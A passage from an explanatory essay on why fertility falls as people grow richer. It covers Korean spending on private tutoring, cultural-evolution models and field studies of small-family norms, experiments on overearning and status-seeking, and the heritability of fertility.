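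Even with these corrections, the effects on schooling are small. A loss of 0.16 years is about two months, so having one fewer child would add little to the schooling of the others. Doepke thinks the effects are weak in rich countries because schooling is free or cheap and laws keep children out of work, so parents do not have to take an older child out of school when a baby arrives. They may still cut back in other ways. According to IZA World of Labor, a study of American families found that an additional child made the eldest 1.2 percentage points less likely to attend private school, but no more likely to repeat a year.

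Parents could still have small families because they believe that investment matters a great deal. If they are wrong, their rules for investment misfire even more badly than Kaplan supposed, because they give up descendants without gaining much education for the children they have. The twin studies also suggest that children from small families in Uppsala did better in school partly because their families differed in other ways. If so, having few children helped later generations even less than the Swedish records suggest.

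### Competition for schooling in South Korea

An education can be expensive even where most schools are public. Many South Korean parents pay for their teenagers to spend evenings at hagwons, private institutes that teach subjects such as maths and English. *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2024) attributes part of the country's low fertility to competition between parents. It assumes that parents care how well educated their children are compared with other children. When one family pays for more lessons, others have to pay more to keep up. Parents do not take this cost to others into account, so they all spend more than they would if they could agree to stop competing.

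Kim and colleagues found evidence of this in the effects of rules that make hagwons close earlier at night. Regions changed their closing times by different amounts. When the changes led richer families to spend less on lessons, poorer families in the same region also spent less, although far fewer of their children had been attending late at night. The most likely explanation is that poorer families had been trying to keep up with richer ones.

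Korean families spent on average 9.2 per cent of their income on each child's education. The poorest fifth of families spent 8.4 per cent of their income per child on private education, compared with 5.1 per cent for the richest fifth. In the invented example, by contrast, every couple spent the same share. If poorer parents have to meet a standard set by the rich, they can afford fewer children. Among couples in which the woman was born between 1970 and 1975, the poorest fifth averaged 1.80 children and the richest fifth 2.03.

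Kim and colleagues built a model of the Korean economy to estimate what would happen if parents stopped comparing their children with others. Fertility would be 28 per cent higher, and childlessness in the poorest fifth would fall from 5 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The rich would then have fewer children than the poor. In the model, another explanation, that Koreans expect mothers to stay at home, mattered less for this generation of women.

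These estimates depend on the model, and competition could account for only part of today's low fertility. South Korea's fertility rate was 0.72 in 2023. Raising it by 28 per cent would bring it to 0.92, still less than half of replacement level.

Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025) report in *Policy Concerns in an Era of Low Fertility* that, among rich countries, fertility tends to be lower where parents worry more about education and practise more intensive parenting. In the United States, birth rates tend to be lower where competition for college is stronger, and in counties where Facebook data show more friendships between poorer and richer people. Such friendships might encourage poorer parents to compare their children with those of the rich. Mahler and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, since they cannot show that comparison caused the differences. In their model, a rise in one group's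 income can reduce births in another, because the second group has to spend more on each child to keep up.

Some of the spending may do little for children. In South Korea, 81 per cent of five-year-olds have private lessons, and an "English kindergarten" costs about 1.5 million won a month, or roughly $1,000. The research institute behind these figures found that private education at such young ages had minimal effects on achievement, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minimal Academic Achievement Effects of Private Education for Infants and Toddlers*. Parents who fear their child will fall behind could still find lessons worthwhile, even if the children would rank in much the same order without any lessons.

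Taxing private education might therefore raise fertility. In Kim and colleagues' model, the best policy for today's parents combines a 22 per cent tax on education spending with a monthly allowance of about $61 per child. This would raise fertility by about 11 per cent and cut education spending by 39 per cent. Later generations would be less skilled and, on average, worse off, so not all of the extra education is wasted in the model.

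Recent figures provide a rough check. The Korea Times (2025) reported that spending on private education for schoolchildren rose by 7.7 per cent in 2024, although the number of pupils fell by 1.5 per cent. In 2025 spending fell for the first time in five years, from 29.2 to 27.5 trillion won, and the share of pupils taking lessons dropped from 80 to 75.7 per cent. The education ministry credited its after-school programmes and broadcast lessons, according to The Asia Business Daily (2026). A federation of teachers' associations instead said in The Financial News (2026) that families' incomes had stagnated and they could not afford to spend more.

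South Korea's current run of rising births began in mid-2024, when spending on private lessons was on its way to a record. If the cost of competition were the main influence on births from year to year, births should have started to recover only after that spending eased, or when parents expected it to ease.

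## How do small families spread through imitation and social ties?

Small families can spread because people copy those they admire or spend less time with relatives who encourage them to have children. In rural Poland, women with little schooling had fewer children if they lived among well-educated neighbours. But imitation can't explain why the first couples chose small families. In rural Bangladesh, economic conditions predicted family size better than cultural influences did.

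Researchers in cultural evolution study how ideas and habits become more or less common as people learn from one another. Their account can be an alternative to Kaplan's and Becker's theories or add to them. If the rewards of schooling give some couples a reason to have fewer children, others may do the same because people they respect have small families.

### Scarce posts and visible people

Copying is often a good way to learn. A young hunter can learn faster by copying the best hunter in the camp than by testing every kind of arrow himself. But he may not know which habits make that hunter successful, so he may also copy how the man paints his bow. This tendency to copy successful or admired people, including habits that did not cause their success, is called prestige bias. It can raise fitness on average and still spread some harmful habits.

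Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, used prestige bias to explain small families. According to a summary of their argument reproduced in Overcoming Bias' *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, many people in modern economies compete for well-paid, respected posts as managers, politicians and other professionals. Those who delay marriage and children to study and build a career have an advantage. Their success gives them more influence than most people, which spreads the values that helped them succeed, and family size falls.

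In Boyd and Richerson's account, "cultural parents" pass on ideas to people other than their own children. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) gives teachers as an example. A teacher with one child may influence hundreds of pupils, who see a respected adult with a long education and a small family. Some of them may follow the same path even if the teacher never recommends small families.

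A habit can spread even if it lowers the fitness of those who adopt it. Genes pass only from parents to children, but a habit can also pass between friends or from teachers to pupils. It becomes more common if it gains more followers in these ways than it loses through smaller families.

Boyd and Richerson point to the Amish and the Hutterites as exceptions that support their account. These religious communities are fairly wealthy but still have large families, and their customs limit the influence of outsiders. But the economic explanation also fits them. Amish children usually leave school at about 14, so their parents avoid much of the cost of preparing a child for a professional career.

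### When relatives have less influence

In *Influences on Communication about Reproduction*, Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2006) offer an explanation that does not depend on prestige. A mother may want her daughter to have a good career but also want grandchildren, while friends and colleagues have no genetic interest in whether the daughter has children. As people move away to study and work, relatives make up less of their social life. Even if relatives encourage births only slightly more than others do, this shift could gradually make ideas about family size less favourable to children.

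Newson and colleagues tested part of this kin-influence hypothesis with a role-play experiment. Each of 379 women read one of 16 versions of a story in which Nicola, who has no children, asks an older woman, Barbara, whether to have a baby. Barbara was either Nicola's mother or her friend. Nicola's age and circumstances also varied. In some versions she was happily married and could easily raise a child, while in others her husband was dying or she planned to raise a child alone. Participants wrote Barbara's reply and then gave their own opinion.

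Compared with the women who had played Nicola's friend, those who had played her mother paid more attention to how hard it would be to raise the child. Their odds of favouring pregnancy were about twice the friends' odds when raising the child would be easy, but only about a quarter of them when Nicola's husband was dying.

This supports the idea that people judge a relative's pregnancy differently, but it is weaker evidence that relatives encourage births. The twofold difference in easy circumstances was not statistically significant. The role also did not clearly affect the advice participants wrote, and the hypothesis is about what people tell each other. Existing norms had a much larger effect. The odds of favouring pregnancy were about an eighth as high when Nicola chose to raise a child alone as when her husband was dying.

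The hypothesis also requires relatives to become a smaller part of people's social circles. *Market integration reduces kin density in women's ego-networks in rural Poland* (Colleran, 2020) examined this in the 22 communities covered by the earlier research on wealth and status. Nearly 2,000 women each named up to five friends with whom they discussed personal matters. They named about three on average, and almost half were relatives. Where a community's market integration was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a family tie between any two people in a woman's circle, including the woman herself, were 13 per cent lower, but the circles were no smaller.

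That is a modest change in the expected direction, but the study did not test whether it led women to have fewer children. Relatives can also disagree about births or discourage them. When relatives move away, parents lose practical help as well as encouragement. Paul Turke suggested in 1989 that couples respond to this loss of help by having fewer children, which could happen even if relatives gave the same advice as everyone else.

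### Can a weak bias have a large effect?

Newson and colleagues used a model to show how small differences in encouragement could add up. Each person favours either large or small families, and each young person learns from one parent and one non-parent. Parents are slightly biased towards teaching a preference for large families, and non-parents towards teaching a preference for small ones. Let *A* be the parents' share of influence, *B* the strength of both biases, and *p* the share of people who favour large families. If nothing else affects preferences, the share in the next generation is:

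*p*′ = *p* + *B*(*A* − *p*)

The share favouring large families therefore moves towards *A*. If parents' influence falls from 80 to 30 per cent, that share will eventually fall from 80 to 30 per cent too, however weak the bias.

A weak bias works slowly. If *B* is 0.1, support falls from 80 to 75 per cent in the first generation, and half of the total fall takes nearly seven generations. By comparison, Sweden's great decline in births took only about 50 years. Frequent conversations between adults could speed up the change, but the model includes only one round of teaching per generation.

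Natural selection also works against the change, because people who favour large families raise more of the next generation. Newson and colleagues include this effect in their full model. In the example above, if people who favour large families have 10 per cent more children than others, support for large families settles at about 54 per cent instead of 30. If they have twice as many, it settles at about 93 per cent.

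Less contact with relatives could therefore contribute to a decline in fertility, but a weak bias alone would be unlikely to sustain a large difference in family size. The explanation is more plausible if people with few children also have disproportionate influence, as Boyd and Richerson proposed.

### How education could carry small-family norms with it

Ihara and Feldman (2004), in *Cultural niche construction and the evolution of small family size*, modelled how small families can spread when people learn from both their parents and other adults. In the model, children inherit their parents' attitude to education. As more families value education, young people learn more from teachers and other adults outside the family. Adults with few children have more time to become teachers or reach other influential positions, so small families are more common among teachers than in the rest of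 the population.

Suppose half of all couples favour small families and raise two children each, while the rest raise three. Couples who favour small families then raise only 40 per cent of the children. Suppose also that people who favour small families make up 60 per cent of teachers, and that each child adopts the preference of either their parents or a teacher.

| Children who learn their preference from a teacher | Next generation favouring small families |
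|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 25% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 55% |

When three quarters of children learn from teachers, support for small families rises from 50 to 55 per cent, even though couples who want small families have a third fewer children. More education can thus turn a fall in support into a rise, even if teachers favour small families no more than before.

The model may also explain why births usually fall later than deaths. Ihara and Feldman assume that education improves survival. Survival can improve as soon as education spreads, but a preference for small families takes longer to pass through the population.

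In a related model, Denton, Kendal and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural niche construction with application to fertility control*, look at how acceptance of contraception spreads among people of the same generation. They include a tendency to conform to what most people think. For someone who does not yet accept contraception, the chance of being persuaded is:

*α* = *hq*(1 + *γe*)[1 + *ψ*(2*q* − 1)]

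Here *q* is the share of people who already accept contraception, and *e* is the share with a high level of education. The other letters measure how easily the idea passes between people (*h*), how much education helps it spread (*γ*) and how strongly people conform (*ψ*). The part in square brackets is below 1 while fewer than half of people accept contraception and above 1 once more than half do, so conformity first slows its spread and later speeds it up.

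For example, let *h* be 0.4 and both *γ* and *ψ* be 0.5. Suppose couples have 20 per cent fewer children if one partner accepts contraception and 40 per cent fewer if both do, and that children are equally likely to take after either parent. While supporters are rare, nearly all of them have partners who disagree, so the idea loses about a fifth of its support each generation because these couples have fewer children. Persuasion can make up this loss only if more than half of the population is highly educated. A small increase in education around that level could start a rapid spread, but might not at other levels.

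### Who has small families first?

According to Colleran's review, these models typically get their results by assuming that high-status people already have fewer children, so they don't explain why the decline began. Competition for prestigious posts could have started it, but researchers would have to show that this competition increased before births fell.

Imitation can also be slow. The poorest English couples did not soon follow the richest in having fewer births, whereas Sweden's middle classes followed the elite within about two decades. If people generally copy those above them, something else must explain why this happened much sooner in Sweden than in England.

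In some places today, prestige bias could even raise births. People who copied the family size of high-income Swedish men would tend to have slightly more children, though not enough to bring back large families.

Kramer, Hackman and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of family planning on fertility behaviour across the demographic transition*, studied the start of a fertility decline in a Maya farming community in Mexico. A paved road built around 2000 made it easier to give birth in hospital, where staff offered women sterilisation afterwards. Women discussed the operation widely and knew who had had it, so they had plenty of opportunity to imitate one another.

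The first women to choose sterilisation had large families, so they did not set an example of having a small one. Among women who were in their thirties when the road opened, those who had the operation already had nearly seven children on average. Women ten years younger had the operation after fewer births, and average family size fell from 5.9 children in the older group to 3.0 in the younger.

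Economic change had begun to affect births before this fall. In the older group, women in households that relied heavily on wage work were about a third less likely to give birth in a given year than other women, after allowing for education and other differences. With only 32 women in the older group and 22 in the younger, the evidence is tentative. It fits a decline that began with changes in work and schooling and then spread partly through imitation. It also shows that adopting a method of birth control is different from adopting a preference for small families.

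### Comparing explanations in Bangladesh

In *A model comparison approach shows stronger support for economic models of fertility decline*, Shenk, Towner and colleagues (2013) compared several explanations for fertility decline using data from Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh. Women there had an average of 6.7 children in 1966 and 2.6 in 2010. In *Study on human fertility models finds those based on economics the most reliable* (SciDev.Net, 2013), Haq reports that the researchers interviewed 799 women married for at least five years and combined this survey with records on about 225,000 people.

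Shenk and colleagues sorted 64 variables into three groups. The risk group was based on the theory that parents have fewer children when more children survive. The economic group covered the costs and benefits of investing in children, and the cultural group covered the spread of small-family norms from elites to everyone else. The researchers then compared how well models based on each explanation fitted the data, which they could do even where the explanations' predictions overlapped.

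The economic models best explained how many children were born and how many survived. The other explanations also had some support, and Shenk and colleagues found signs that several causes worked together.

This is good evidence that work and investment in children matter, but it does not rule out cultural influence. Education can raise the cost of having children and also introduce women to people with small families. Shenk emphasises the first effect, arguing that parents will invest in fewer children if they expect schooling to lead to jobs. Nurul Alam, a co-author of the study, told Haq that educated women may also learn norms that favour small families. Education may have helped to start the shift to smaller families, but in areas of Bangladesh where fertility is low, women with and without education now use contraception at the same rate, according to Ubaidur Rob of the Population Council,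 a research organisation.

Much else in Matlab changed during the same decades. *Life Course Timing of Mortality Exposure and Fertility Behavior* reports that infant mortality has fallen to about 25 deaths per 1,000 births, from nearly 200 during epidemics in the 1960s and 1970s. People have also moved away from farm work. When mortality, jobs, schooling and ideas change together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

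### Educated neighbours in Poland

Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014), in *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, compared women with their neighbours. If family size depends only on a woman's own circumstances, two similar women should have similar numbers of children wherever they live, but if people also learn from those around them, the number should also depend on how educated their neighbours are.

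Colleran and colleagues studied the same 22 Polish communities, which were close together and shared a religion and an ethnic background. A one-standard-deviation increase in a woman's own education was associated with 13 per cent fewer children. The same increase in her community's average education was associated with 18 per cent fewer, regardless of her own education. They predicted 3.25 children for a woman in the least educated community and 1.64 for a similar woman in the most educated one. They controlled for differences in wealth, farming, market integration and population density.

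Women without higher education accounted for these differences between communities. They had fewer children and better-educated friends where more of their neighbours had been to university or college. Competition to invest in children could explain a difference between communities, but Colleran and colleagues expected it to affect highly educated women most, and they found no sign that it did.

Family sizes were also more alike in communities with higher average education, even where women's own levels of education varied widely. This fits the idea that people were converging on a shared norm. The kin-influence hypothesis cannot easily explain the effect of educated neighbours, because women in more educated communities did not have a smaller share of relatives among their friends. Women might instead have copied people with prestige, followed the majority or copied whichever family size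 they saw most often.

The evidence for imitation is indirect. Educated communities may have had better schools or jobs that the study did not measure, and women who wanted small families may have moved to those communities. A single survey also could not show whether women changed their plans after their neighbours did.

### Why the explanations are hard to separate

Culture can affect family size by changing what parents think a child needs. Newson and colleagues give the example of a couple with a three-bedroom house who believe that every child should have their own bedroom. They may not have a third child because they can't afford a bigger house. Housing costs would then limit the size of their family, but only because of a belief they may have learned from other people.

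Copying can also be a reasonable response to economic change. If successful parents have two children and pay for a long education, another couple may decide that this is the best way to prepare children for work. Or they may copy those parents out of admiration, without working out the benefits. In either case, they would have a small family and spend heavily on education. Poorer South Korean families cut spending on private lessons when richer ones did, perhaps because they felt less pressure to compete, or perhaps because they took the richer families as their guide to what a child needs.

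Comparing regions by language and religion can help to separate the effect of costs from the spread of ideas. Colleran and colleagues note that births have often fallen at different times in neighbouring regions with similar economies, especially where the regions differ in language, religion or ethnicity. Declines have also spread between regions that share a language or religion but differ in wealth. Costs alone do not easily explain this pattern, but ideas could spread through those social ties. However, regions that share a language may also share labour markets, so comparisons need to account for jobs as well.

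Colleran's review proposes studying the origin, spread and persistence of low fertility separately, because each may have different causes. Colleran later argued more broadly, in *A Theory of Culture for Evolutionary Demography* (2024), for combining research on individual decisions with research on how information passes between people. The chapter also calls for more fieldwork on what having children means to the people involved. Statistics can show that women with educated friends have fewer children, but interviews could help establish whether those friends changed what the women wanted or what they thought they could afford.

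A policy trial could provide stronger evidence. Suppose a government gave an allowance for a third child to randomly chosen families in some towns and to none in others. If births rose only among families who received the money, the allowance's direct effect on costs would be enough to explain the rise. If births also rose among their neighbours, imitation would be a possible explanation. But the neighbours might also have had more children because parents around them were competing less, so researchers would need to measure what the neighbours spent on education.

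## Why do people keep seeking wealth and status?

People keep seeking wealth mainly because it helps with almost anything they want to do, whether or not they want children. But some of this striving goes beyond what is useful. In one experiment, people put up with an unpleasant noise to earn more than twice as many chocolates as they ate, although they knew they couldn't take the rest home. In a survey, about half the respondents preferred a lower income if it put them ahead of others.

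Philosophers distinguish instrumental goals, which people seek as a means to something else, from final goals, which people seek for their own sake. Money is an instrumental goal for a woman saving for a flat and a final goal for a miser who never means to spend it. Both may work the same long hours, so we can't tell which kind of goal a person has from hard work alone.

There are four main explanations for why people keep seeking wealth and status. All four can be true of the same person, but they make different predictions about when that person will lose interest in having more.

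| Explanation | Why people want wealth or status | When they should lose interest |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved desire | Ancestors who wanted rank or possessions left more descendants | Not necessarily ever, even if having more brings no benefit |
| Learning | Money has so often led to good things that getting it feels rewarding | Perhaps when it has bought nothing for a long time |
| Usefulness | Money helps with almost any aim | When they have enough for all their aims |
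| Competition for position | Some goods go only to people who are ahead of others | When they are safely ahead |

### Money as a tool and as a drug

Natural selection cannot have given people a desire for money as such. Money has existed for only about 3,000 years. *Money as tool, money as drug* (Lea and Webley, 2006) considers this too short a time for people to have adapted to it genetically. People from cultures without money also start using it quickly when they move to a society that has it. Any evolved desire behind the pursuit of money must therefore be for something older, such as the rank and resources that brought larger families in preindustrial societies.

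Lea and Webley compare money to a tool and to a drug. People want a tool for what it does, and money is very good for exchanging one thing for another. A drug, in their broad sense, triggers a desire without providing the benefit the desire evolved for. For example, saccharin tastes sweet but provides none of the energy of sugar. A cuckoo chick's gaping mouth makes other birds feed it as if it were their own.

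Lea and Webley conclude that money acts as both a tool and a drug. They think its drug-like appeal draws on human instincts for trading and for playing with objects. Part of their evidence is a brain-imaging study in which the prospect of immediate payment activated regions associated with immediate reward, even though the payment was credit at an online bookshop and the goods would take days to arrive. They argue that this is the opposite of what we should expect if people want money only for what it buys later. But good news can please people immediately even when the benefit comes later, as when a student is happy to get a university place months before the course starts.

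*Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006), a critical reply in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, argues that the contrast between tools and drugs is too loose to reveal much about money. Lea and Webley themselves accept that someone could stretch either metaphor to cover all the facts. It is more informative to look at what people and animals do when extra money is no longer useful to them.

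### How a means can become an end

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people first want money only for what it buys. They come to associate it so closely with those things that they want it for itself, and the desire to have money often grows stronger than the desire to spend it. Mill said the same of power and fame, which also help people to get other things. He thought that people who want money for itself are not simply confused, because having it has become part of what makes them happy.

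In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that a motive can outlive the need that created it. A sailor may first go to sea to earn a living and still long for it years later as a wealthy banker. He no longer needs a sailor's wages, so the need that started his longing can't explain why it continues.

B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour through its history of reward, offered a more mechanical account. A token that has led only to food should appeal mainly to a hungry animal, but one that has led to food, water and many other rewards should appeal to an animal whatever it currently lacks. Skinner thought money had acquired its power over people in this way.

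### Chimpanzees that worked for poker chips

Experiments with chimpanzees show how a means to a reward can become rewarding itself. In the 1930s, John Wolfe taught six young chimpanzees at Yale to put poker chips into a machine that gave them a grape for each one. They then worked as readily for chips as for grapes, according to Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947). A male named Moos once lifted an 18-pound handle 185 times in ten minutes to earn chips, brushing each one to the floor instead of picking it up.

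The chimpanzees still cared about what the chips could buy. They did no work for brass slugs, which fitted the machine but produced no grapes. Moos almost always lifted the handle at least 100 times if he had no chips, but only 13 times if he started with 30. He was much less interested in earning chips when he already had some, though he wasn't aiming for a fixed total, since he stopped with 43 chips instead of 100 or more.

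*Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* (DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014) describes another of Wolfe's tests. Chimpanzees that had gone 16 hours without food or water could choose between black chips, which they could exchange for peanuts, and yellow chips, which they could exchange for water. They generally chose the chips that matched their current need.

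DeFulio and colleagues tested Skinner's idea about money with pigeons, which pecked a key to light small lamps that served as tokens. Some tokens could be exchanged only for food, some only for water, and others for either. When each token took the same number of pecks, thirsty pigeons produced more of the all-purpose tokens than of the single-purpose ones. This fits Skinner's account, but we would also expect it if the pigeons simply found the all-purpose tokens more useful.

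Beran and Parrish (2021) argue in *Non-human primate token use shows possibilities but also limitations* that an animal may only be showing a conditioned response if it exchanges every token immediately. To treat tokens as money, it must also be able to save them. Among Wolfe's chimpanzees, Velt stopped working if he had to wait an hour to spend his chips, while Moos and Bimba collected chips they couldn't spend until the next day.

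Primates can also value tokens in ways that leave them with less food. Beran and Parrish describe a study in which ten capuchin monkeys chose between one token worth three pieces of food and up to five tokens worth one piece each. Four monkeys chose whichever option brought more food. Another four preferred the three-piece token even when the alternative was worth four or five pieces. The last two preferred the larger number of tokens, even when it was worth less. These two probably had trouble combining the number of tokens with their value, rather than caring more about tokens than about food.

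A monkey called Trader came closer to treating exchange as an end in itself. He learned to swap coloured chips for different foods. After eating a lot of his favourite, he sometimes offered chips for bread, which he wouldn't eat, or offered yellow chips, which bought nothing. A writer in Natural History thought he simply enjoyed making a deal, which would fit Lea and Webley's idea of a trading instinct. But people had rewarded Trader for handing things over since he lived in a zoo, so he may have been acting out of habit.

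These experiments show that animals can learn to find tokens rewarding, but did not properly test Allport's claim. A proper test would check whether animals keep working for tokens that could once be exchanged for food but no longer can, whereas the brass slugs could never be exchanged for anything.

### Earning more than one can use

With people, researchers can remove the usefulness of extra earnings more completely. *Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which people listened to pleasant piano music at a computer. They could press a button to interrupt the music with a noise like sawing wood, and a set number of noises earned them a chocolate. In a second phase, they could eat their chocolates but not earn more. They knew from the start that they would have to leave uneaten chocolates behind and that their only aim was to be as happy as possible during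 the experiment, according to a description quoted by MindBlog (2013).

Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) reports that people who had to listen to 20 noises to earn each chocolate earned 10.7 on average but ate 4.3. They listened to about 214 noises, but could have stopped at 86 and still earned every chocolate they ate. People who needed 120 noises per chocolate listened to more, about 300, and earned 2.5 chocolates on average.

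The participants don't seem to have enjoyed listening to noise to earn chocolates. In another version of the experiment, some participants had to stop earning at 12 chocolates, though they could keep listening. They listened to fewer noises than participants without a limit and said they were happier, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*.

Hsee and colleagues call this behaviour mindless accumulation, because people worked until they were tired instead of until they had enough. Another experiment supports this explanation. Participants earned jokes that all had to appear on a screen within three minutes, so anyone who earned too many had no time to read them. The best number was about 6.6. Participants earned 11.3 on average, but those who were first asked how many they wanted earned only 6.9 and were happier. If people had wanted a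 large stock of jokes for its own sake, thinking about the number would probably have made much less difference.

Another reason some people may overearn is that pursuing wealth matters more to them. *When enough is not enough* describes a similar experiment with 153 people, in which greedier participants overearned more. In a follow-up survey of 297 people, greedier people did not seem to dislike work any less, but they placed more importance on pursuing wealth. Asking how much they need might not be enough to stop them from striving.

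Earning a few extra chocolates can also be sensible if people don't know how many they will want. People have much stronger reasons for caution in ordinary life, because they can save money for illness or old age, or pass it on to their children, whereas the participants had to leave their extra chocolates behind. Hsee told Chicago Booth Review that the results suggest a possibility about real life but do not directly apply to it.

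### Do greedy people have more children?

If a strong desire for more still served its evolutionary function, people with that desire should tend to have more children. Hoyer, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2022) examined this in *Greed*, using a representative sample of 2,367 Dutch people. They measured greed by how far people agreed with statements such as "I always want more".

Greedier people had slightly higher household incomes, though their own incomes were no higher. They also had fewer children (the correlation between greed and number of children was −0.19), but age could explain much of this. Participants were aged 16 to 95, and older people, who have had more time to have children, tended to be less greedy (the correlation between age and greed was −0.37). If the correlation between age and number of children were 0.5, for example, age alone would produce a correlation of about −0.19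 between greed and number of children (−0.37 × 0.5).

Hoyer and colleagues found that many of the links between greed and life outcomes disappeared once they controlled for age. The study is therefore poor evidence that greed reduces births, but it also gives no sign that greed leads people to have larger families. Greedier people were also less satisfied with their lives, even after controlling for age and gender.

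### When being ahead is useful

People may also keep working because their rivals do. If there are only fifty houses near the best school, doubling everyone's income would mainly raise the price of those houses without letting more families live there. But a family whose income stayed the same while others' doubled could be outbid. Competition for such limited goods can keep people striving however rich their society becomes, as South Korean parents' spending on private lessons suggests.

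In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), the economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway examined how much people care about their relative position. They asked staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary societies with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income with the higher rank. People cared much less about their relative position when the choice was about holidays.

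Since prices were the same in both societies, those who chose $50,000 were apparently willing to give up half of what they could buy to be ahead of others. But some may have doubted that prices would stay the same. With $100,000 in a society where others earn twice as much, a person might expect to lose out on the best homes and schools. The choice was also hypothetical, so nobody had to live on the smaller income.

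In *Inequality at Work* (2012), David Card and colleagues told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed their co-workers' salaries. Employees who earned less than the median for similar staff in their department became less satisfied with their jobs and more interested in finding another. Those who earned more than the median did not become more satisfied. Nobody's pay had changed, so the comparison must have mattered. It may have hurt people's pride, but they could also have learned from it that they were underpaid and might do better elsewhere.

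### Does more money make people happier?

If wealth were useless beyond a modest level, rich people who kept pursuing it would seem to be making a mistake. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' everyday happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year, although people with higher incomes still rated their lives more highly. Matthew Killingsworth later found no such limit when he used a smartphone app to ask people how they felt during the day.

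Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the smartphone data with Barbara Mellers in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). They found that happiness kept rising with income for most people, but among the unhappiest fifth or so, it rose until about $100,000 a year and then levelled off. Their explanation is that money relieves some kinds of misery but not others, such as grief or depression.

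Happiness may also raise people's earnings, but lotteries provide evidence that money itself affects well-being. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller.

In the smartphone data, happiness rises roughly in line with the logarithm of income. This means that going from $50,000 to $100,000 is associated with about the same gain as going from $100,000 to $200,000. An extra dollar therefore matters less to a rich person, but that does not mean a person should work less when wages rise. Suppose someone works *h* hours at an hourly wage *w*, gains *b* × ln(*wh*) from the income and bears a burden *c*(*h*) from the work. The best number of hours is where one more hour adds as much burden as benefit:

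*b*/*h* = *c*′(*h*)

A higher wage makes each hour of work bring in more money, but it also makes extra money matter less. In this example the two effects cancel, so people should work the same hours at any wage unless they also have income from another source.

Actual working hours have followed a similar pattern. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would let people work far fewer hours a century later. Output per hour in the United States more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012, but Chicago Booth Review reports that the average working year fell only from 1,963 hours to 1,790, about 9 per cent. At 2012 productivity, fewer than 500 hours would have produced as much as a full working year did in 1950. Americans evidently wanted more than they had produced in 1950, but they need not have been accumulating mindlessly, because most people can find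 a use for more money, unlike the participants with their chocolates.

Wealth might still do less for a whole society than for one person. Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but that economic growth did not make the country as a whole happier. Economists still dispute this. If he was right, part of the benefit of a higher income comes from earning more than others, which not everyone can do.

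### Is status a basic motive?

Money is useful mainly because people can exchange it, but people also seek respect, which they cannot spend. In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (2015), Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland reviewed the evidence and defined status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives from others. This is different from wealth or power, so a poor but skilled musician may have more status than a millionaire.

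"Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?" concludes that the desire for status is fundamental. To count as fundamental, a desire must affect people's well-being, lead them to act in many different settings, exist across cultures, and not depend on some other motive. People whose peers respect them tend to be happier and healthier, and people work to gain respect and react strongly to losing it.

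But respect is also useful, because respected people find it easier to get help, jobs, friends and partners. These benefits could explain both why they are happier and why others want to be like them. Evidence that status improves people's lives therefore can't show that they want it for its own sake. To show that, researchers need to offer people status that brings no other benefit.

For *Status as a Valued Resource* (2004), Bernardo Huberman, Christoph Loch and Ayse Önçüler ran contests in several countries in which winning one stage brought public recognition, including applause, but no money. Participants gave up some of their expected winnings for a better chance of that recognition. This is better evidence that people value status in itself, though some participants might have hoped that a good impression would help them after the experiment.

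The contests cannot show where such a desire comes from. Selection may have favoured people who wanted respect, or people may learn to want it because praise from parents and teachers often comes with other rewards. Children everywhere depend on the goodwill of others, so it is hard to find anyone who has not had the chance to learn to want respect.

### Planning for aims other than children

A drive can lose its evolutionary function and still help people get what they want. A couple who use their savings to buy a home, travel and retire early may leave no more descendants than a poorer couple, but saving was a sensible way to reach their goals. American lottery winners, for example, were quick to buy homes but had hardly any more children.

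Ordinary motives therefore explain most of why people keep striving. People want security, comfort, the freedom to choose their work and a good start for the children they have, and money helps with all of these. Even long hours in a rich country can be a reasonable response to high wages or to competition for homes and schools.

The evidence that this drive also persists when it doesn't serve people's own aims is narrower. Hsee's participants worked for chocolates they would never eat, but a similar excess in the joke experiment mostly disappeared when people stopped to think. Greed and the desire for recognition seem harder to explain away, because greedy people value the pursuit of wealth itself and contestants paid for applause. But someone who wants admiration for its own sake gets what he wants when he is admired, even if he has no children.

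## Is natural selection restoring the link between resources and children?

Natural selection is probably not restoring the link between resources and children, at least not fast enough to notice. It may slowly be making people want more children, which would raise the birth rate. But in Iceland, Britain and the United States, selection has recently worked against genetic variants linked to longer education, because people who carry more of them have had slightly fewer children.

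Natural selection would restore the link between resources and children only if people with traits that help them gain resources left more descendants than others. A higher birth rate alone would not restore it. If everyone came to want four children, the fertility shortfall would shrink, but rich and poor might still have families of the same size.

### Do large families run in families?

People who want many children tend to have more of them. If their children share that wish, it becomes more common in each generation, which is why some argue that small families cannot last. Contraception lets selection act more directly on that wish, because couples can now choose how many children to have.

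How fast this happens depends partly on the heritability of fertility, which is the share of the variation in people's number of children that is associated with genetic differences between them. *The Biodemography of Fertility*, a review, gives a range of zero to just over 40 per cent. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (2026) cites an estimate of about 15 per cent from a study of the intervals between births.

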